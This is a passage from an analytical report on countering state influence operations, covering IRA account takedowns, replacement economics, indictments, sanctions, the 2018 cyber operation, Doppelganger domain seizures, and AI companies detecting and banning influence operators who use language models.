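When investigators find part of a network, they can remove it immediately or watch it to find the rest. Chad Greene, then Facebook's director of security, described the company's approach in an essay published with Stamos's. Facebook usually waited while it was still learning about a sophisticated operator, because a removal would warn them, and removed the accounts when further study turned up little. It removed amateurs quickly because it expected to find them again, and it acted at once if someone was in physical danger.

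An approaching event could lead Facebook to speed up or delay a removal. Facebook hurried the July 2018 removal because an event was near. In other cases, Greene wrote, the company might wait until closer to an event to give the operators less time to regroup.

Suppose a platform has found 40 of a network's 100 accounts and would find another 50 if it watched for two more weeks before removing any. Waiting leaves the 40 known accounts online for 14 extra days, or 560 account-days in total, but lets the platform remove 50 accounts it would otherwise have missed. If every account does the same harm each day, waiting reduces total harm as long as those 50 would otherwise have stayed online for an average of more than about 11 days after the two weeks ended (560/50).

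Investigators had good reason to watch IRA personas, which often lasted for years. Watching is less useful against a network like "Sneer Review", whose main accounts often seem to have been created for a single post. By the time investigators have mapped such a network, many of its accounts have already served their purpose, though watching may still help identify the operators.

Removals work better when platforms act together. Howard and colleagues found that the IRA's Twitter accounts kept posting for more than nine months after its Facebook activity stopped. The IRA used its remaining accounts to complain about suspensions and to send people to platforms that had not yet acted.

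### What came back

The IRA's output grew quickly before the main removals. According to Howard and colleagues, its monthly average rose between 2016 and 2017 from 2,442 to 4,234 posts on Facebook and from 2,611 to 5,956 on Instagram. Of its 200 busiest days on Instagram, 197 were in 2017. This growth was not a recovery, because no platform had yet removed the network, but it suggests publicity alone did not discourage the company.

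DiResta and colleagues conclude that the IRA shifted much of its activity to Instagram in 2017, as the press covered its work on Facebook and Twitter. The takedown probably didn't cause that shift, because Instagram posts peaked in May and fell sharply from August, before Facebook announced its first removals. The IRA's posting on Facebook also increased that year. The move to Instagram is clearer after the takedown, when Instagram accounts made up 99 of the 141 accounts and pages that Facebook removed in November 2018, and 50 of the 51 it removed in October 2019.

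DFRLab describes a second wave of more than 1,000 IRA accounts on Twitter, which stayed active until June 2018. The IRA had opened some of them before it lost the first wave. It opened @JohnCopper16, a supposed Trump supporter, on September 4, 2017, two days before Facebook announced that it had found the network. @KaniJJackson, which posed as a black woman who opposed Trump, opened a day later. It gained 27,000 followers in about nine months, but it also followed 23,000 accounts, so many of its followers may have only been following it back. One of its tweets about the Parkland school shooting got more than 5,000 retweets.

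The second wave was much less active than the first. It posted about 43,000 tweets from November 2017 onward, roughly 180 a day. The IRA's accounts had posted over 92,000 in September 2017 alone, about 3,000 a day. DFRLab attributes the drop to Twitter's mass suspension.

The drop may look larger than it was, because most of the 228 accounts that Twitter later attributed to another network had appeared in mid-2017. But even if those accounts posted half of September's tweets, the daily rate would still have fallen by 88 percent. (DFRLab also counts more than 290,000 automated posts, mostly from late 2017 and 2018, which is hard to reconcile with its other totals.)

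Later networks on Instagram had fewer followers per account:

| Removal | Instagram accounts | Followers per account | Approximate maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 99 | 12,600 | 16 months, with a few exceptions |
| October 2019 | 50 | 4,900 | 9 months |
| March 2020 | 85 | 3,100 | 8 months |

These averages are rough, because Facebook counted each person once, even if they followed several accounts. The later accounts had less time to grow, which explains part of the decline, but followers per account fell to a quarter between the first and last rows while the maximum age only halved. The comparison also leaves out any networks that Facebook never found, which may have done better.

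Trying to stay hidden probably also limited how many followers the operators gained. *The IRACopyPasta Campaign* (François, Nimmo and Eib, 2019) found that accounts in the October 2019 network posted little original writing. Many of their posts were screenshots of Americans' tweets, which reduced the risk of mistakes in English but gave the accounts little personality. One account copied a post by Senator Bernie Sanders and got 105 likes, while the original had more than 65,000. Over half of the accounts had fewer than 5,000 followers. Gleicher told Global News that hiding carefully makes it harder for operators to build an audience.

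A language model would remove one reason for this trade-off. The operators could use it to write original posts in fluent English, without the errors that François and colleagues found, such as "What a bullshit", and to give each persona a distinct voice. They would still need to disguise their devices and internet connections, but doing so does not make posts dull.

Peace Data, the 2020 fake news outlet, had even less time on Facebook. Its operators set up their accounts and pages in May, and Facebook suspended them on August 31, as Stubbs (2020) reported for Reuters. The English-language page had only about 200 followers, according to the International Business Times.

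### Networks that expect to be removed

Some operators prepare replacements in advance. In June 2020, Twitter announced that it had removed 7,340 accounts linked to Turkey's ruling party, the AKP. Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee (2021), in *Information Operations in Turkey*, looked for their replacements. They chose 13 live accounts that closely resembled the removed ones and had interacted with them. They then collected every account that followed, or was followed by, any of the 13, and kept those opened in 2020. This gave them 7,973 suspected replacements, slightly more than the number of accounts Twitter had removed.

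Many of the suspected accounts may be genuine, because ordinary AKP supporters could follow the same accounts. Twitter had suspended 2,454 of the suspected accounts (31 percent) by December 2021. That is a better estimate of how many were fake, though Twitter also suspends genuine users. If all 2,454 belonged to the operation, it had replaced at least a third of its lost accounts by the end of 2020.

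The operators made it easy for followers to find the new accounts. Some profiles named a backup account, and others announced that Twitter had suspended the user's previous one. The older accounts also promoted the newer ones. In January 2020, the last month in which most of the surviving older accounts tweeted, they interacted with the newer accounts 530 times. Most of these interactions were retweets, and 72 were "follow trains", tweets that list accounts for readers to follow.

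Merhi and colleagues also argue that the operators designed the network to survive a takedown. As evidence, they show that the network stayed closely connected without the 915 accounts that were most open about their role. This is weak evidence, because those were only 8 percent of the accounts analyzed, and deleting the same number at random also made almost no difference. The backup accounts are better evidence of planning.

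The researchers compared usernames, profiles and contacts, and identified 169 of the newer Turkish accounts as direct replacements for removed ones. Using the same method, they found 151 replacements between two sets of Chinese accounts that Twitter had removed, but only three between two Russian sets. This is probably because the Turkish accounts openly supported the government, so they could tell their followers that they had returned. Covert operators have to choose between keeping their followers and hiding the connection to the removed account. An IRA persona that came back under a similar name would have led people to ask why Twitter had suspended the first one.

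Spamouflage, the pro-China network, returned repeatedly without much of an audience. According to CyberScoop's *The worst part about finding Facebook disinformation is finding it again*, the network began in the summer of 2019 with attacks on protesters in Hong Kong. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube were still removing its accounts a year later. Facebook already had a tool that used data from earlier removals to block networks that tried to return, and said it also looked for them manually. Gleicher told CyberScoop that such operators "keep coming back", sometimes with new infrastructure or better disguises.

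Before the 2026 midterms, the network was still replacing removed accounts on X, and its operators had apparently bought or hijacked an account with a large following. Buying an account lets an operator skip the months needed to build an audience, as long as the followers stay.

### The arithmetic of replacement

A simple calculation shows why removal hurts some networks much more than others. If an operator opens accounts at a steady rate and each lasts equally long, then:

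live accounts = accounts opened per day × average lifetime in days

Suppose an operator opens 10 accounts a day and each lasts 100 days, so the network has 1,000 live accounts with an average age of 50 days. If each account gains 10 followers a day, the average account has 500 followers and the network has 500,000 in total. If the accounts instead only comment on other people's posts, and each account's comments get 1,000 views a day from the start, the network gets a million views a day.

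The table shows what happens when the platform removes accounts twice as fast, and when the operator responds by opening more. All the numbers are invented.

| | Opened per day | Lifetime | Live accounts | Total followers | Comment views per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 10 | 100 days | 1,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Lifetime halved | 10 | 50 days | 500 | 125,000 | 500,000 |
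| Creation rate doubled | 20 | 50 days | 1,000 | 250,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Creation rate quadrupled | 40 | 50 days | 2,000 | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |

Halving the accounts' lifetime cuts total followers to a quarter, because the network has half as many accounts at any time and each has half as long to grow. Doubling the creation rate brings the audience back to only half its original size, so the operator would have to open accounts four times as fast to recover fully. For the commenting network, halving the lifetime only halves the views, and doubling the creation rate restores them all.

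Halving the average lifetime of accounts cuts the total audience to a quarter even if removals strike at random and some accounts survive much longer than others. The result depends more on the assumption that accounts grow steadily. A few IRA accounts had most of the followers, so removing those would have done far more damage than the calculation suggests. Removing bought accounts does less damage than the calculation suggests, because they arrive with an audience.

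The calculation may also overestimate how many views commenting networks keep when their accounts are removed sooner. If a platform shows comments from new accounts to fewer people, halving the accounts' lifetimes cuts their views by more than half. Platforms could make removals more effective by limiting the reach of new accounts' comments.

### What replacement costs

When people wrote the comments, wages were a large part of the cost. Staff on the IRA's English-language team earned about $700 to $1,000 a month, and Ludmila Savchuk's quota was 165 to 215 posts and comments over two shifts. If employees worked 15 shifts a month, each item cost roughly 40 to 80 cents in wages.

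A model can write a short comment for far less than a person can, so accounts become a larger share of the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a new account costs 50 cents, a human-written comment 60 cents and a generated one a tenth of a cent. The table shows the total cost per comment, including a share of the account's cost.

| | Account removed after 1,000 comments | Account removed after 20 comments |
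|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 60.05 cents | 62.5 cents |
| Language model | 0.15 cents | 2.6 cents |

Removing accounts early raises costs by only 4 percent for the human-run network but about 17-fold for the one that uses a model. Fast removal therefore affects an AI-run network's budget more than it did the IRA's.

But at these prices, an operator could still post 10,000 generated comments for $260, which few governments would struggle to afford. Merhi and colleagues describe opening large numbers of accounts as "relatively cheap and easy", while Twitter spends significant resources on finding them. To change that, a platform has to make accounts harder to get. If each account cost $10 instead of 50 cents and lasted for 20 comments, a generated comment would cost about 50 cents, almost as much as the 60 cents in wages for one written by hand.

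### Making new accounts harder to use

Platforms can make accounts harder to create by checking phone numbers or identity documents at registration, and can limit what new accounts are allowed to do. The best evidence from the IRA's operations that such restrictions work comes from advertising. In 2015 and 2016, the IRA did not have to go through an authorization process to buy political ads on Facebook. When the network in Ghana and Nigeria later tried to buy them in the United States, Facebook repeatedly rejected the ads because the buyers had not been authorized. Gleicher reported that the network spent less than $5 on ads aimed at Americans, none of them political.

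Advertising is an easy place to add a check because relatively few people buy political ads, whereas a check at registration affects everyone who joins. Stamos acknowledged that many human rights activists have to hide their identities to stay safe, and a platform that demanded documents would drive some of them away. Phone checks are less intrusive, but an operator can rent numbers or use accounts that someone else has already verified.

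Limits on comments would target reply networks more directly. In the example above, suppose the platform made new accounts wait 14 days before commenting on strangers' posts. An account that lasted 100 days could comment for 86 days, but one that lasted 20 days could comment for only six. The wait would make fast removal much more effective, since an account removed within two weeks would never comment on a stranger's post.

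An operator could get around a waiting period by opening accounts early and leaving them idle, as the IRA did with many of its Twitter accounts. The wait would work best if the platform also looked for accounts with linked registration details and did so before those accounts began to comment. Operators would have to pay for and maintain accounts for weeks before they were useful, and would lose that money and work whenever the platform found a batch.

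A waiting period before new accounts can post would mostly inconvenience genuine users. If a million people and 5,000 fake accounts joined a platform in a month, it would silence 200 real newcomers for every fake account. It would be especially disruptive on a site like Reddit, where most newcomers begin by replying in existing threads.

Limiting how many strangers' posts a new account can comment on each day would do less harm than banning such comments. If the limit were five, many newcomers would never reach it, but an operator whose accounts had each commented on 20 a day would need four times as many accounts to post the same number of comments. The limit would still hinder some people who join because they have something urgent to say, such as a witness answering questions after an attack.

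## Indictments, sanctions and the 2018 cyber operation

When platforms remove accounts, the people who ran them can open more. Governments can act against those people directly by charging them with crimes, freezing their money, attacking their computers or seizing their web addresses. The United States used the first three measures against the IRA, but no court tried an IRA employee, and the company closed only after Prigozhin led a mutiny in 2023.

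| Measure | Main aim | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | Punishment, or exposure if an arrest is unlikely | IRA indictment, February 2018 | Russia does not extradite its citizens |
| Sanctions | Cost | Blocks on Prigozhin's companies, yacht and planes | Little effect on people with no money or business abroad |
| Military cyber operation | Delay | Disruption of the IRA's internet access, November 2018 | The effect may end with the outage |
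| Domain seizure | Delay and cost | 32 Doppelganger domains, September 2024 | New domains are cheap |

### The charges

On February 16, 2018, a grand jury charged 13 Russians and three companies. Twelve of the Russians had worked for the IRA, and the other was Prigozhin. The companies were the IRA itself and two that Prigozhin controlled, Concord Management and Consulting and Concord Catering. The indictment charged all 16 with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It also charged the IRA and two employees with conspiracy to commit wire and bank fraud, and the IRA and four employees with identity theft.

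Part of the evidence about Prigozhin, who turned 55 on June 1, 2016, was a sign wishing "Dear Boss" a happy 55th birthday. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, an IRA persona persuaded an American to hold the sign outside the White House three days earlier, on May 29, and explained that the boss was "our funder".

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* states that prosecutors did not allege that any American knowingly took part or that the operation changed the result of the election. They also did not charge anyone with spreading false or divisive opinions. Conspiracy to defraud the United States covers more than cheating the government out of money. Prosecutors must prove that people agreed to use deceit to obstruct a lawful government function and that at least one of them took a step toward doing so.

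The indictment named three government functions. The Federal Election Commission collects reports from anyone who spends more than $250 in a year on messages that expressly support or oppose a federal candidate. The Justice Department registers people who do political work for foreign organizations. The State Department issues visas and relies on applicants to answer truthfully. Prosecutors alleged that the IRA had deceived all three agencies by hiding who paid for its ads, who organized its rallies and why its employees wanted to visit the United States.

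Concord Management asked the court to dismiss the charge, arguing that no law prohibits "interfering" in an election and that the case threatened protected speech. Judge Dabney Friedrich of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused in *United States of America v. Concord Management & Consulting LLC* (2018). Friedrich wrote that prosecutors had focused on "a course of deceptive conduct" rather than on what the defendants said, and that using words to commit fraud does not make it protected speech. Facebook used similar reasoning when it removed accounts for misleading people about who ran them, regardless of what they posted.

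The ruling still left prosecutors with a difficult case, because they would have had to prove an intent to deceive the government, not only Facebook users. Friedrich discussed an earlier case in which sellers passed off cheap wine grapes as an expensive variety. Their fraud led wineries to send false reports to a federal agency, but an appeals court rejected the conspiracy charge because the government hadn't proved that the sellers meant to obstruct the agency. Prosecutors would likewise have had to show that Concord knew, at least in general terms, that American agencies collected the information it was hiding. Friedrich added that they might also have to prove that the planned activities required disclosure.

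### How Concord fought the case

Prosecutors probably did not expect any defendant to appear in court, but Concord Management hired American lawyers. *Foreign Hackers Have Made It Harder for the U.S. to Prosecute Them* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) examined 24 US cases against hackers linked to foreign governments and found that nobody had contested such charges before. The defendants the United States had arrested in earlier cases had all pleaded guilty.

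Concord risked very little, because a company cannot go to prison and this one had no presence in the United States, but it could demand to see the evidence. emptywheel's *How the Concord Management Prosecution Fell Apart*, a blogger's analysis of the court record, reports that prosecutors gave the defense about four million documents and considered 3.2 million of them sensitive. Some of the sensitive documents described how investigators had identified the people behind the accounts. Concord's lawyers asked to share the sensitive documents with Prigozhin, who had made himself an officer of the company, arguing among other things that only he could say whether "Putin's chef" meant Putin's cook or Putin's boss.

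Someone also altered and circulated some of the less sensitive documents. According to CyberScoop, prosecutors said in a court filing that this appeared to be a disinformation campaign to discredit investigations of Russian interference.

On March 16, 2020, weeks before the trial was due to start, prosecutors asked to drop the charge against both Concord companies. emptywheel's *Yevgeniy Prigozhin Wins His Asymmetric Legal War Against DOJ* (2020) quotes their reasons. They complained that Concord wanted the benefits of the American legal system without its obligations. It had resisted subpoenas, failed to produce a representative when ordered to, and submitted a declaration from Prigozhin that prosecutors believed was false. They also argued that even a conviction would have brought no meaningful punishment. A decision to classify some information had reduced the evidence they could use in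 open court, so they had to choose between a weaker case and revealing secrets.

Friedrich granted the request the same day and barred prosecutors from bringing the charge against the companies again. Just Security's *Barr Is Dismantling Charges Filed by Mueller* presented the dismissal as part of Attorney General William Barr's wider reversal of the special counsel's cases. Hinck and Maurer doubted that the motive was political, because dropping the charges against only these two companies would have made little sense. Their argument is persuasive, but prosecutors explained the classification decision in a secret addendum, so outsiders cannot check why they lost the use of evidence so late.

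Prosecutors said they would keep trying to arrest the individual defendants, according to Law & Crime, but none has stood trial. Richard Pinedo, the Californian who had sold bank account numbers to the IRA, did go to prison, on a six-month sentence.

### Exposure and its limits

Prosecutors also charged Elena Khusyaynova in 2018. She was the chief accountant of Project Lakhta, the wider group of operations that included the IRA. They filed the complaint in September and made it public on October 19, less than three weeks before the midterm elections. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Charged with Interfering in U.S. Political System* describes detailed accounts of spending on activists, social media ads, domain names and proxy servers. Khusyaynova has not faced trial either.

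The complaint helps show whether the earlier measures had hurt the operation. Project Lakhta's proposed budget was more than $35 million for January 2016 to June 2018, including more than $10 million for the last six months. The monthly average rose roughly 60 percent, from about $1 million in 2016 and 2017 to about $1.7 million in early 2018. The platforms had removed most of the IRA's known accounts by then, and the indictment came out in the middle of those six months. These were proposed budgets that also covered operations in Russia and other countries, so spending on operations aimed at Americans may have fallen, but Prigozhin's companies evidently planned to continue.

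The IRA's staff used the indictment as material for posts. Lawfare (2018) noted that one post in the complaint, written by someone who prosecutors said worked for the same operation, suggested sending the indicted IRA employees to Guantanamo.

Legal action has a better record as a way to publish evidence. Prosecutors can obtain bank records and private emails that no researcher or platform could demand, and much of what the public knows about the IRA's budget, departments and managers comes from these two cases. Hinck and Maurer add that governments can use charges to show who was responsible, respond to public pressure for action and identify targets for sanctions. Some defendants are also caught later, such as Su Bin, a Chinese citizen charged with stealing aerospace secrets. The IRA's employees therefore have good reason to avoid countries that might extradite them, although this limit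 on their travel may not be enough to make them resign.

Exposure can also show operators how investigators found them, and a defendant like Concord can use a trial to learn more. A government could inform the public without the risk of a trial by publishing its findings instead of charging a company. But a published report would not let it arrest anyone, and readers would have less reason to trust claims that prosecutors did not have to be ready to prove.

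### Sanctions

The United States had sanctioned Prigozhin in December 2016 and the Concord companies in June 2017, over Russia's actions in Ukraine. The IRA's output on Facebook and Instagram still rose in 2017, so those sanctions did not stop it from paying its staff.

In March 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned the IRA and the 12 employees whom prosecutors had charged a month earlier. It also imposed further sanctions on Prigozhin and the Concord companies for funding the IRA. The Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections* explains that such sanctions block any property under US jurisdiction and generally bar Americans from doing business with the people listed. Blocking property would hardly affect someone who earned about $1,000 a month in St. Petersburg and had no American bank account. The ban on doing business could matter more,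 because the IRA relied on American platforms, servers and payment companies. But its staff already dealt with those companies under false names, and the ban works only if a supplier knows who the customer is.

Prigozhin had more to lose. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. targets yacht and planes of Russian financier for election meddling* (2019) reported that the Treasury targeted his yacht and private planes in September 2019, so that foreign ports and airports would risk penalties for serving them. The Treasury also named six IRA employees over interference in the 2018 midterms, but four were already on the previous year's list.

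Later rounds of sanctions mainly concerned Prigozhin's other businesses. In September 2020 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned eight people and seven organizations for supporting his operations in the Central African Republic, helping Russia's security service or evading earlier sanctions. It targeted his network in Africa again in April 2021 (*Treasury Escalates Sanctions Against the Russian Government's Attempts to Influence U.S. Elections*, 2021). The evasion suggests that the earlier sanctions had caused some inconvenience, but that his companies had found ways around them. It is hard to tell how much the sanctions reduced the money available for fake accounts, which cost little compared with a private army.

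### Cyber Command's operation

The US military also acted against the IRA. In October 2018, US Cyber Command, which runs the military's computer network operations, began sending IRA employees emails, pop-ups and text messages, telling them that it knew their real names and that they should not interfere in other countries' affairs. The main report on the operation, a Washington Post story that the Los Angeles Times reprinted, relied on unnamed officials. Two people told the Post that some IRA managers were so worried that they began searching internally for whoever was leaking staff details.

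Cyber Command then disrupted the IRA's internet access around the midterm elections on November 6. "They basically took the IRA offline," one person familiar with the operation said. Officials said the aim was to stop the IRA from spreading doubts about the results while election workers counted the votes. They also said the IRA's employees complained to their system administrators.

Accounts of the attack differ on how long it lasted and what it did. The first report said that the disruption covered election day "and a day or so afterward". In July 2020, when President Trump confirmed that he had ordered the operation, Nakashima wrote in *Trump confirms he ordered cyberattack on Russian trolls during midterm elections* (2020) that it had lasted several days. The Federal News Agency, a media outlet linked to the IRA, dated the attack to November 5. According to Meduza's *News agency tied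 to Russia's ‘troll factory’ says it was targeted* (2019), the agency claimed that the attackers got in through an infected iPhone, disabled two of the four hard drives in an office server and erased data on rented servers in Sweden and Estonia. The agency said that its site had stayed online and called the attack a "complete failure". But sources inside the troll factory told BBC Russian that the attack had "wiped out the servers" of its American department, according to Global Voices.

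Both sides had reasons to exaggerate. American officials were describing the first major use of powers that Trump and Congress had granted that year, and the Federal News Agency wanted to look unharmed. The attack probably did some damage, since the agency admitted losing data, but even wiping the servers would not have removed the IRA's accounts from Facebook or Twitter. Employees who had the account passwords could have posted from a phone or another building.

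Senator Mike Rounds credited Cyber Command with helping to prevent successful Russian interference in the midterms. No public evidence can separate the operation's effect from that of other measures. Facebook was also blocking suspected IRA accounts after the FBI's tip on November 4, so a fall in posts that week could have had either cause. US officials had also concluded before the attack that Russia's campaign was less aggressive than in 2016. Nobody has published a comparison that isolates the operation's effect, which would require hourly records of posts from accounts that the platforms had not yet blocked, ideally including accounts run from offices that Cyber Command did not attack.

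Some officials had modest aims for the operation. One told the Post that it was partly meant to "inject a little friction", and another doubted that it would change the mind of "the decision-maker at the top". Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, called such an attack "more of a pinprick". Two scholars writing in The Conversation argued that coercion usually requires clear signals of what a country can and will do, which covert operations tend to hide. They also warned that Russia might retaliate against more important targets, such as the electricity grid. According to Coda Story, the Kremlin's spokesman cited the attack as a new reason to support a bill for a "sovereign internet" under Russian state control.

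Even a two-day delay can be valuable during a vote count, when false claims about the count do the most harm. The IRA would have had little use for those claims a month later. The same cyber operation in an ordinary week would have achieved almost nothing.

### The end of the IRA

Prigozhin denied any connection with the IRA for years. In November 2022, on the eve of the US midterms, he said he had interfered in American elections and would continue to. In February 2023 he said he had founded the IRA and run it for a long time. By then he was publicly leading the Wagner Group, his private army, in Ukraine, and he apparently thought boasting about his role would help him more than denying it.

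In June 2023 Prigozhin sent Wagner fighters toward Moscow in a brief mutiny against Russia's military leadership. About a week later his media group, which included the Federal News Agency, announced that it was closing, and Russian outlets reported that the troll factory was shutting down too. The company had survived more than five years of American charges and sanctions, and it closed because the Russian state broke with Prigozhin. He died in a plane crash that August.

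The work continued after the closure. The IRA had operated under a series of company names since 2014, including MediaSintez and GlavSet, and its managers and methods could move to new employers just as easily. Prigozhin's Foundation to Battle Injustice was still attacking American candidates in September 2026. Researchers have also linked the Storm-1516 campaign to what remained of his network, and people connected with a successor organization were using commercial AI models in 2026. These links vary in strength, since a former IRA employee may use the same skills in a new job that has no other connection to the IRA.

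### The Doppelganger domains

On September 4, 2024, the Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 domains used by Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that spreads fake news articles. Some of the sites imitated real outlets, including The Washington Post and Fox News, using slightly different web addresses. Prosecutors said the Social Design Agency and Structura, two Russian companies, ran the campaign with a Russian nonprofit under the direction of Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior Kremlin official.

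Prosecutors relied on trademark law, because the sites copied the names and logos of real publishers, and on money-laundering law, because people under sanctions had paid American companies for domains. This again let them avoid the question of whether the articles were true. The sanctions gave prosecutors a legal basis for seizing the domains, but they had not stopped the two Russian companies from working. The European Union had listed both companies in July 2023, and the United States in March 2024.

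The operators registered new domains and continued. Their posts usually linked to throwaway sites that forwarded readers to the fake articles, so the operators could replace a seized address without rebuilding the network. Doppelganger accounts were still posting in German on X before Germany's federal election in February 2025. The operators probably lost days or weeks of work to the seizure, much as they do when a platform removes an account with few followers.

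Legal action against Doppelganger, like that against the IRA, revealed far more than it prevented. The internal plans and meeting notes that prosecutors published may have mattered more than the domain seizures. These documents described the campaign's targets and who was giving the orders, and researchers could use them to connect sites and themes that they had previously studied separately.

### Acting against operators who use AI

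An operation that uses a language model needs fewer staff, which leaves a government fewer people to name, frighten or persuade to talk. Suppose that each employee has a 1 percent chance of leaking in any month, independently of the others. An office of 80, about the size of the IRA's American department, would have a 55 percent chance of at least one leak a month. An office of three would have a 3 percent chance, and about a 30 percent chance over a year. The numbers are invented, but the IRA did lose secrets through its staff, and messages like Cyber Command's would reach far fewer people in a mostly automated operation. But losing one frightened employee out of three would do much more damage than losing one out of 80.

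An operation with generated personas may not need to pay activists or buy ads, but it still has other costs found in Khusyaynova's financial records, including internet connections, accounts and often domains. Seizing Meliorator's two domains cut off the email it used to register new accounts, which did more harm to the operation than seizing one of Doppelganger's many interchangeable sites. Domain seizures are therefore most useful when a network depends on a domain it cannot quickly replace.

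Prosecutors may find less to charge in a network that only posts free comments. It has no ads to report and no visa applications to falsify, which removes two of the three kinds of deception in the IRA case. It may still break the law on registering as a foreign agent. But the February 2025 Justice Department memo that disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force also told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under that law to conduct resembling traditional espionage. A future administration could reverse that instruction.

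Governments have the best chance of punishing contractors. Recent operations that used AI involved an advertising agency in France, a technology company in Istanbul and a marketing firm in the Philippines. Such firms have offices, bank accounts and other clients, so a fine or a lawsuit could hurt them far more than an American indictment hurt employees in St. Petersburg. But local law must prohibit what they did and local authorities must want to act, which is less likely when the client is the local government, as it apparently was in the Philippines.

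Governments can also charge people in their own countries who work with foreign operators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Russian Intelligence Officers Charged with Conspiring* describes a case against four Americans and three Russians over a campaign that the Russian security service allegedly directed. In September 2024 a jury convicted all four Americans of conspiracy, while the Russians remained out of reach of U.S. authorities. A network of generated personas can operate online without such helpers, but holding a rally still requires real people.

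## Banning operators from the AI models they use

An operator who drafts posts with ChatGPT or Claude sends the drafts to an American company, which can study the operator's instructions, work out who is giving them and close the account. Nobody outside the IRA could read the drafts its specialists wrote in 2016. OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A ban alone probably does little to hinder operators, because they keep their social media accounts and can switch to another model. But the investigations behind the bans have uncovered front organizations and internal reports that social media platforms had little chance of seeing.

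### How an AI company finds an operation

A single request rarely shows that an account belongs to an influence operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a good deal of suspicious activity in a "gray zone", because people also translate texts, edit code and build websites for innocent reasons. Someone who asks for a short complaint about electricity prices may just want to post one. Investigators therefore have to consider what else the account asks for and who seems to be using it.

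OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which the operators gave instructions in Russian, asked for comments mostly in English and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. They connected through VPNs because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia. Many Russians use VPNs and want help with English, but the request to hide their nationality is much harder to explain innocently. Working hours can be another clue. The accounts in OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) produced English comments and Spanish news articles on a schedule that matched business hours in mainland China.

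Some leads come from other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into scammers in Cambodia that began with a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI later passed further information to other companies and the authorities.

Investigators can link accounts that work on the same projects. In the August case, one ChatGPT user wrote posts for a German-language Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), and another made logos for a dozen channels, including that one. Both users also promoted the International Burke Institute, the fake research institute at the center of the operation. AI companies presumably also compare sign-in addresses and payment details, as platforms do.

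The next step is to search social media for the text and images that the model produced. Varied wording defeats many detectors but not this search, because the company that runs the model has every version the model wrote. Each match also connects a public account with a particular ChatGPT user. The method is less reliable if operators rewrite or translate the text before posting it, and very short comments may match by coincidence.

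The AI company then bans the operation's accounts on its models and can share what it found. Sharing matters because the ban leaves the operation's social media accounts online. Brandt reports that Meta acted against related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing OpenAI's information on the Burke Institute. AI companies that share such tips do some of the work that the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force did before 2025.

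### What the company can and cannot see

| Evidence | AI company | Social media platform |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and drafts | Yes, including text that nobody posted | No |
| The operators' working language | Yes | Only from traces, such as keyboard marks |
| Internal reports | Yes, if operators use the model to write or edit them | No |
| Accounts that published the text | Only by searching public posts | Yes |
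| Views, likes and followers | Only the public counts | Yes, with more data for spotting fake ones |
| Work by people or other models | No | The posts, but not who or what wrote them |

Operators also use models for office work, which gives investigators evidence that used to require a leak or a court order. KPBS (2025) reported that the operators of "Sneer Review" had ChatGPT write a performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation. Employees have a reason to exaggerate in performance reviews, so the reviews are better evidence of an operation's methods than of its results.

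OpenAI sees only the part of an operation that passes through its model. In the Burke Institute case, the operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts and replies to Substack users, but not the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI examined the website separately and found that 34 of the 36 articles it sampled were copies of work published elsewhere. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so someone had probably machine-translated it. A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

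### Dark Clark

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two operations that spread their messages through seemingly independent organizations or journalists. It called the Russian operation "Dark Clark", after a persona named Mia Clark. Its operators targeted Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and other Latin American countries, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation and sometimes to influence domestic politics.

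The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for a superior whom OpenAI could not identify. In most cases, the company did not see them create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny. But Antoniuk reports that they also had ChatGPT forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio clips. Some of this material appeared online, and fact-checkers and officials had to rebut some of the claims.

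The operation also ran a front organization, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators, posing as Mia Clark, hired local researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. The center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research by people who apparently did not know that Russians employed them. IRA-linked operators had recruited freelancers for Peace Data in much the same way in 2020. Research on the Indian diaspora does little to harm Ukraine, so the operators may have wanted to build the center's reputation before using it for something else.

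The most elaborate scheme took place in Peru. The operators claimed in their reports that in May 2026 they had emailed schools from an address that appeared to belong to Lima's regional education authority. The emails told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. The operators said that some schools had complied and sent back photographs. They also claimed to have placed stories about the events in the Peruvian and Polish press.

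OpenAI found matching stories in both countries, some quoting a Polish member of the European Parliament. That confirms the press coverage, but the account of what happened in the schools seems to come largely from the operators' own reports, and OpenAI warned that they had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI still rated the operation Category Five, the second-highest level on the Breakout Scale and the highest it had given any operation it had disrupted.

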